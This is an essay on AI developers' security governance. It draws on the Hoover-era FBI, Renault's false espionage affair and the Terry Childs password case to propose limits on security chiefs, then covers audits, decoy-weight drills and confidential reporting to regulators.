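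In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King at his current address or any later one, which the FBI took to include hotel rooms and friends' homes. Over nearly two years the FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms, partly to discredit him. It needed nobody's approval for microphones until March 1965. After that it needed the attorney general's, but it told Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach about some of the microphones aimed at King only after installing them. A reporter told Burke Marshall, a senior Justice Department official, that the FBI was offering unfavourable information about King. When Marshall asked the bureau for a report, an official replied that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wanted Marshall to know that he was a "damned liar".

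Hoover's superiors rarely examined the FBI's operations themselves. Even when the Justice Department reviewed the FBI's covert operations against domestic groups after his death, it agreed to rely on summaries the FBI had written. One summary described an anonymous letter meant to divide the Blackstone Rangers and the Black Panthers in Chicago. It left out that the letter would warn the Rangers' leader of a plot to kill him, and that the FBI considered the Rangers prone to shooting.

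Unlike Bennett, the FBI put almost everything in writing, and its officials approved operations through well-defined internal channels. The paperwork did little to restrain them because hardly anyone outside the bureau read it. In 1975 and 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines for FBI investigations and created an office to examine misconduct across the department.

### Renault's imaginary spies

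In January 2011 Renault suspended three executives, Michel Balthazard, Bertrand Rochette and Matthieu Tenenbaum, and later dismissed them. The company said it had proof that they had taken foreign money and sold strategic information, according to Fox News' *Renault agent arrested, accused of fake spy claim*. The accusation came from its security staff. The Independent reported that French counter-intelligence found no evidence of foreign payments. In March the Paris prosecutor announced that the Swiss and Liechtenstein bank accounts at the centre of the case did not exist, and Renault's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, apologised to the three men (City A.M.'s *Renault apologises to staff over false spy claims*).

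Police detained Dominique Gevrey, a member of Renault's security department who had worked in defence intelligence, as he boarded a plane for Guinea, according to The National's *Spying saga still haunts Renault chief Ghosn*. He faced a preliminary charge of organised fraud. In IndustryWeek's *Ex Renault Security Chief Sues Over Sacking* (2011), he says he relied in good faith on a source he does not name. Whether he invented the story or believed it, Renault had dismissed three people over bank accounts that nobody had confirmed.

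All three men who ran security lost their jobs, including its head, Rémi Pagnie, whom Ghosn had chosen personally (WardsAuto's *Renault Board Cleans House Over Alleged Corporate-Espionage Debacle*). The chief operating officer resigned, but Ghosn stayed. Of the three managers falsely accused of spying, Tenenbaum returned to the company and the other two refused, according to Auto123. Renault also settled with a fourth manager, whom it had dismissed in 2009, and gave him a new post (Renault, 2011).

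Prosecutors suspected a scam, not a bid for control of the company. Still, of the four cases, this one most clearly shows the problem of private knowledge of a threat, because Renault's leaders were ready to believe in spies and relied on their own security staff to tell them whether the company had any.

### Terry Childs and the passwords

Terry Childs was the principal engineer of San Francisco's city computer network. In July 2008, during a dispute with his managers, he refused to give them working passwords, which nobody else had. The network kept running, but the city could no longer administer it. Police arrested him, and after more than a week in jail he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. A jury convicted him of a felony in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists him with other insiders, including the spy Robert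 Hanssen.

Childs argued that he was protecting the network from people who should not be given the passwords. An honest security officer might say much the same when refusing a chief executive's order to copy the weights. But the officer would be refusing a single order, whereas Childs kept control of the whole system. It was also unclear whose order he should have accepted. If the city had named in advance who could overrule him, it would have learned much sooner whether he was being careful or just refusing to give up control.

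### Five limits

Five limits could let a security function stop a chief executive without being able to take his place. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each limit would have helped in the four cases.

| Limit | Bennett | Hoover | Renault | Childs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse but not command | Yes | A little | No | No |
| Separate people judge the evidence | Yes | Only if they saw the files | Only if they checked the accounts | No |
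| Fixed term | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Audit of the security team's own access | Only if he had to keep records | Only if auditors saw the files | Probably | Yes |
| Hearing for the accused | Only before someone other than Ford | A little | Yes | A little |

A head of security with the power to refuse but not command could block a copy of the weights or suspend an account, but could not dismiss anyone, make a copy herself or tell engineers how to train a model. This rule would have removed most of Bennett's power but left Hoover most of his, because it came from information. Childs did his damage by refusing, so refusals need a limit as well. A committee of directors should be able to overrule a refusal in writing, and the suspension of an executive's account should lapse after, say, three days unless the committee renews it. The company should also divide the most important passwords between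 people in different departments, for the same reason it requires two-person approval.

At Renault, the security staff made the accusation and the executives decided what to do, but this formal separation was worthless because the executives didn't test the evidence. The Justice Department made a similar mistake when it accepted the FBI's summaries. Whoever judges a case needs the original evidence, and if a source must stay secret, an outside lawyer can question that source in private.

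Fixed terms have the longest record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974) says the term is meant to shield the director from improper pressure and to stop a director becoming "too independent and unresponsive". Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) similarly calls the term both a ceiling and a floor. Ten years is longer than a president can normally serve, so a director could expect to serve under more than one president. The 1974 bill allowed a second term, but the law Congress passed in 1976 allows only one, so a director has no reappointment to seek.

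The FBI director's ten-year term has done more to prevent long tenures than to protect directors from early dismissal. The president can still dismiss a director at any time, and the committee relied on the Senate to reject a successor if the reason for the dismissal was poor. But when President Trump dismissed James Comey in May 2017, less than four years into his term, the Senate confirmed a replacement within three months. Limits on tenure can also be waived. Presidents Johnson and Nixon exempted Hoover from compulsory retirement at 70, and in 2011 Congress let Robert Mueller serve two extra years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018). A developer could give its head of security a single term of about five years, and should not let a chief executive who likes the incumbent extend it.

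An audit of the security team's own access would show whose files investigators had opened and under which case number. The Church Committee found that the FBI's internal inspectors were mainly concerned with efficiency, not legality. When GAO reviewed the bureau's domestic intelligence work in the mid-1970s, the attorney general denied its auditors proper access to the investigative files. A developer's auditors would therefore need a written right to see the original files. The developer's systems should also record investigators' searches automatically, because someone like Bennett would leave no records to audit. In San Francisco, a routine check could have revealed that one man held all the passwords before any dispute began.

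A hearing before the final decision could have let the three men at Renault ask the banks to confirm that the men did not have the alleged accounts. It would have helped Hoover's targets less, because the FBI seldom accused them directly. The head of security also needs the right to a hearing, or a chief executive could remove her with an accusation. Renault held Gevrey's dismissal meeting without him while he was in jail.

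### Too many overseers

Each of these limits gives another person something to supervise, and critics argue that this only blurs responsibility. They say that each overseer relaxes because the others are watching, and that after a failure they can all blame one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that one diligent overseer has a 50 per cent chance of catching an abuse. Three equally diligent overseers working independently would have an 88 per cent chance between them. But if the presence of the others makes each one careless, and each one's chance falls to 20 per cent, their combined chance is about 49 per cent, slightly worse than the single diligent overseer's.

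Hoover's career gives the critics some support. In 1949 President Truman set up a committee to coordinate domestic intelligence and had Hoover, the FBI director, chair it. The Church Committee concluded that this apparently made the director more powerful and weakened the cabinet's control. In 1962 the job passed to a division of the Justice Department whose two top officials had come from the FBI, and the division largely deferred to the bureau. The critics can also point to the Department of Energy, where overlapping offices made it hard to find out who was responsible for security at the weapons laboratories.

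But Truman's committee failed at least partly because the man it should have controlled was in charge of it. Responsibility blurs much less when each body has its own decision to make than when several share one. The Church Committee wanted more supervision of the FBI, with clear lines of authority, duties to report and approval in advance. At a developer, the directors' committee could decide whether to dismiss the head of security, an auditor could check her investigators' searches, and an outside lawyer could establish the facts about an accused executive. It would then be fairly easy to tell who should have prevented a failure.

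Outside overseers can be captured too, and adding a layer to watch them only moves the problem up a level. At Ford, the chain of oversight ended with the people who held the voting shares. At a developer whose founder controls the votes, the founder can replace the directors and then the head of security, who has no comparable way to remove the founder. A security chief with too much power is therefore a more realistic danger at a company with scattered shareholders and a passive board. Where a founder has control, the chief is much more likely to have too little power than too much.

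## How to test whether a security function is independent

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a head of security has too little power, too much or about enough, because the company itself wrote most of what they can read about it. Financial auditors face a similar problem. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its accounts, an auditor checks whether a control would work if people followed it, and separately whether people with the necessary authority do follow it. For example, a two-person approval rule is badly designed if the chief executive picks both approvers, and it fails in operation if everyone waives it for him.

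The standard also ranks tests by how much evidence they normally produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and carrying out the control again. Asking people is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works. Concluding that a control doesn't work generally takes less evidence than concluding that it does.

### From published policy to drills

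A published policy is weak evidence of independence, since a company can write one without changing anything else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) assessed 12 AI companies' published commitments on managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary), and gave "we may" less credit than "we will". The median company scored 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent on governance. Most companies had not made the stronger governance commitments that some of their peers had. A company that matched the best of these on each point would have scored 75 per cent on governance.

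| Governance item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
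| All governance items | 49% | 35% | 12% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for having people who can challenge management, and even the top scores are weak evidence that such people exist. OpenAI scored 50 per cent for having an internal safety advisory group, but its leaders can make decisions without the group. NVIDIA got the same score partly for interviewing its engineers about risks, but those interviews don't give anyone the standing to contradict an executive.

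Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents rather than practice, and checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. The criteria cover AI risk in general, so a high governance score doesn't show who can dismiss the head of security.

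Charters and contracts are better evidence of independence because they give someone a right they can enforce. An assessor should read the head of security's employment contract and written mandate, as well as the charter of the board committee she reports to, and check who can amend each one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide, and the lowest stops at roughly this point. An audit at that level takes a few weeks to a few months, costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. It can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents, but not between the documents and what people do.

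To find those gaps, the assessor needs records of refusals, exceptions and warnings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and checking whether any model was released despite unresolved objections. To test a security function in the same way, the assessor can find an executive's request that security staff refused, then trace whether the refusal held and what happened to the person who refused. The assessor should choose the cases from the company's systems, because a company asked for examples will supply its best ones.

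The second level of audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme includes such records. It would take months and cost $1 million or more, and it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors, which is a poor assumption if the question is whether a chief executive is hiding something. At the third level, auditors could examine anything and would see safety exceptions as they happened. The fourth adds unannounced inspections and separate audit teams that share no dependencies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

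Interviews rank lowest in the accounting standard, but they become much more useful once the assessor has the records. An administrator shown her own approval in a log can explain who asked for it and whether she felt free to refuse, though she may not answer candidly. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or want to protect their pay. The paper recommends private, credibly anonymous interviews and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to disclose. Anonymity is hard to promise when only five people can approve a copy of the weights, so an assessor might also interview approvers who have left.

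The strongest test is a drill in which the chief executive asks for something he shouldn't get. Accounting auditors test controls in a similar way, by carrying them out again. Suppose the chair of a directors' committee and an outside auditor choose a date, and the auditor locks away a dated description of the plan. That evening the chief executive, who has agreed to take part, phones an administrator and asks her to copy a model to his laptop without the usual second approval. The file is a decoy, so nothing leaks if she complies. The auditor records whether she refuses, whether she tells the head of security, and how long the news takes to reach the directors. Neither the administrator nor the head of security knows about the drill beforehand, and nobody loses pay or promotion for failing it.

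Without the dated description, a chief executive caught making a real request could claim it was a drill. Regular drills also make refusal easier, since an administrator can tell her boss that she has to treat every odd request as a possible test. NVIDIA already promises regular safety drills in its framework, but their purpose is to test its emergency plans.

Passing a few drills is only weak evidence that a security team is independent, although a single failure shows that it can give in to improper requests. A team that gives in to one improper request in four still has a 32 per cent chance of refusing all four in a year of quarterly drills. Its chance of passing every drill falls below 5 per cent only after 11 drills. Drills also can't reproduce months of real pressure from someone who decides on promotions.

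### Who audits the security function, and who audits the auditor

Somebody has to run these tests regularly, and at large companies that is usually internal audit, a team that reports directly to the board and checks how the rest of the company manages its risks. Gomez and colleagues use professional auditing standards and research on AI governance to compare ways an AI developer could set up such a team. Their paper covers four main choices but does not test them at a developer.

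A developer first has to decide what its auditors will examine. They can look at the models, the systems that protect them, or governance, including who can override a rule. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay current longest, but they can miss failures in the systems. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident-response procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An audit of independence therefore needs to cover both the security function's authority and its access logs.

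Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees can examine sensitive material without sending it outside the company, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. Annual audits are the normal baseline for high-risk areas. A developer can add a six-to-eight-week review after a shock, such as the release of a model without the required approval, and can use software to check logs continuously.

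The last choice is how much auditors may see, from organisation charts to model weights. More access gives them better evidence but also increases the number of people who could leak sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors inspect the most sensitive material only in a closed environment that records what they do and prevents them from taking data out. They leave open which staffing arrangement works best, how to audit controls specific to AI, how continuous auditing would work in practice, and how to divide the work between internal audit, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board.

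Internal audit would be well placed to examine the security function, provided that neither the head of security nor the chief executive can dismiss the auditors or edit their findings. Auditors who recently worked in security should not check controls they helped to design. The security team would log the auditors' access to sensitive systems, so each team could partly monitor the other.

An outside firm can then check the internal auditors, though Homewood and colleagues point out that the firm may give false assurance to keep a large client, particularly if it also sells the company other services. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining big accounting firms, which know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, with AI evaluation groups, which have the opposite strengths.

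Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to check the outside firms, like the body that supervises American accounting firms. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. The audited company would not pay for the audit at the higher levels of assurance. These safeguards are sensible, but the proposal would also share the full audit report with executives. If the audit concerns an executive's own conduct, independent directors should read the report first and decide when the executive sees it.

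A company can also spoil an audit by withholding evidence. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor whose work the company has restricted must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. The same rule would suit assessments of AI developers. If a developer won't release its executives' access records, the assessor should decline to give a verdict rather than give a favourable one with a caveat.

### Confidential reports to regulators

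Regulators may get evidence that the public never sees. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but lets them decide most of what the reports contain. In April 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposed a common standard in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Each developer would argue why using its riskiest internal model is acceptably safe, and would add an update within 14 days of any change or serious incident that undermined that argument.

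For insider threats, the report would cover three things:

- **Means:** how much more harm an insider could do with the internal model than with public ones, and whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk jobs, how often staff break security rules, and how many people the insider-threat programme has flagged.
- **Opportunity:** how many people can use, retrain or copy each kind of model, how many can use versions with fewer safeguards, whether the company logs every interaction, which actions need several approvals, and how the defences performed when testers played an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

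Delaney and colleagues would put this material in a confidential annex, because a description of the monitoring and access rules could help a malicious insider evade them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers attack their systems. The secrecy is justified, but it offers little protection against a chief executive, who can presumably read what the company submits.

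The proposed counts also don't separate executives from other staff. The annex would be much more useful for judging independence if it also gave the number of executives with each kind of access and named whoever can dismiss the approvers. Delaney and colleagues want developers to explain any evidence they leave out, so a company that omitted its leaders' access would at least have to give a reason. They concede that the value of reporting is limited by the regulator's ability to assess it.

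### Eight questions for an invented lab

Suppose a lab's head of security reports to the chief executive and briefs the board once a year with the chief executive present. The lab's published policy requires two approvals for any copy of the weights and applies to "all staff". An assessor asks eight questions.

| Question | The lab's answer | A better answer | What the better answer affects |
|---|---|---|---|
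| 1. Who can dismiss the head of security? | Chief executive | Chief executive, if independent directors consent | Verdict |
| 2. When did she last meet directors alone? | Never | Last quarter, at a scheduled meeting | Verdict |
| 3. Who can change the list of approvers? | She can, on his orders | Nobody, unless an approver he can't dismiss agrees | Verdict |
| 4. Who can delete the access logs? | Head of IT, who works for him | Nobody, and an outside auditor holds a copy | Verdict |
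| 5. Who handles a complaint about him? | General counsel | Independent directors | Verdict |
| 6. How many exceptions did executives request last year, and how many did she refuse? | Twelve requested, none refused | Twelve requested, three refused, and all three refusals held | Confidence |
| 7. Who last audited her department? | A consultancy she hired | Internal audit, which reported to directors | Confidence |
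| 8. What happened in the last drill? | The lab has never held one | Staff refused, and directors heard within a day | Confidence |

Judging by the lab's answers, the security function is not independent of the chief executive, although it may be very good at stopping breaches by anyone else. A better answer to question 1 alone would not change that. The head of security would be harder to dismiss, but the chief executive could still have the evidence deleted, and she would have no chance to report him in private. With better answers to questions 1, 2 and 4, she could find a breach, tell the directors and probably keep her job. The answer to question 5 then determines whether the case goes to someone who can act on it.

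If the lab had a better answer to question 3, however, and every copy needed the same approver's consent, the two-person rule would bind him even if he dismissed the head of security. The assessor could then say that the lab controls copying properly but would still handle other misconduct badly.

Better answers to the last three questions would not make the lab's security function independent, because a chief executive who tolerates refusals, audits and drills can stop tolerating them. A bad result on one of those questions could still outweigh good answers to the first five. If staff handed over the decoy file within ten minutes, the good answers would show only that the lab had designed its rules well.

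The organisation chart is a poor guide by itself, because the answers to the assessor's questions could all improve while the head of security still reported to the chief executive for daily work and formally briefed the full board once a year. But the assessor needs to know whether a founder controls the board seats.

### A record with no refusals

In answer to question 6, the lab reported twelve requests and no refusals. The executives may have asked only for reasonable things, or the team may approve whatever they ask for.

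Suppose a director thinks it equally likely that the team is independent or compliant, and that executives make at least one improper request in 40 per cent of years. An independent team refuses every such request, so it has no refusals in 60 per cent of years. A compliant team never refuses. After one year without refusals, the director should put the chance that the team is independent at about 38 per cent, down from 50. After three such years, she should put it at about 18 per cent, if executives' conduct in one year is unrelated to their conduct in the next. In practice an honest chief executive will probably stay honest, so her confidence should fall less than that, but a record without refusals still shouldn't reassure her.

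A record with no requests at all is even harder to believe. In Ivanti's survey, 49 per cent of executives had asked to bypass a security measure within a year. If a lab had ten executives who were each as likely to ask, independently of one another, the chance that none of them asked in a year would be less than one in 800. More likely, they asked informally and nobody wrote it down.

Setting a target for refusals would make a security team's record weaker evidence of independence, because the team could meet the target by turning down a few harmless requests, such as permission to read email on a personal tablet. An assessor should instead start with the most dangerous requests the team granted and ask each approver separately what would have happened if they had refused.
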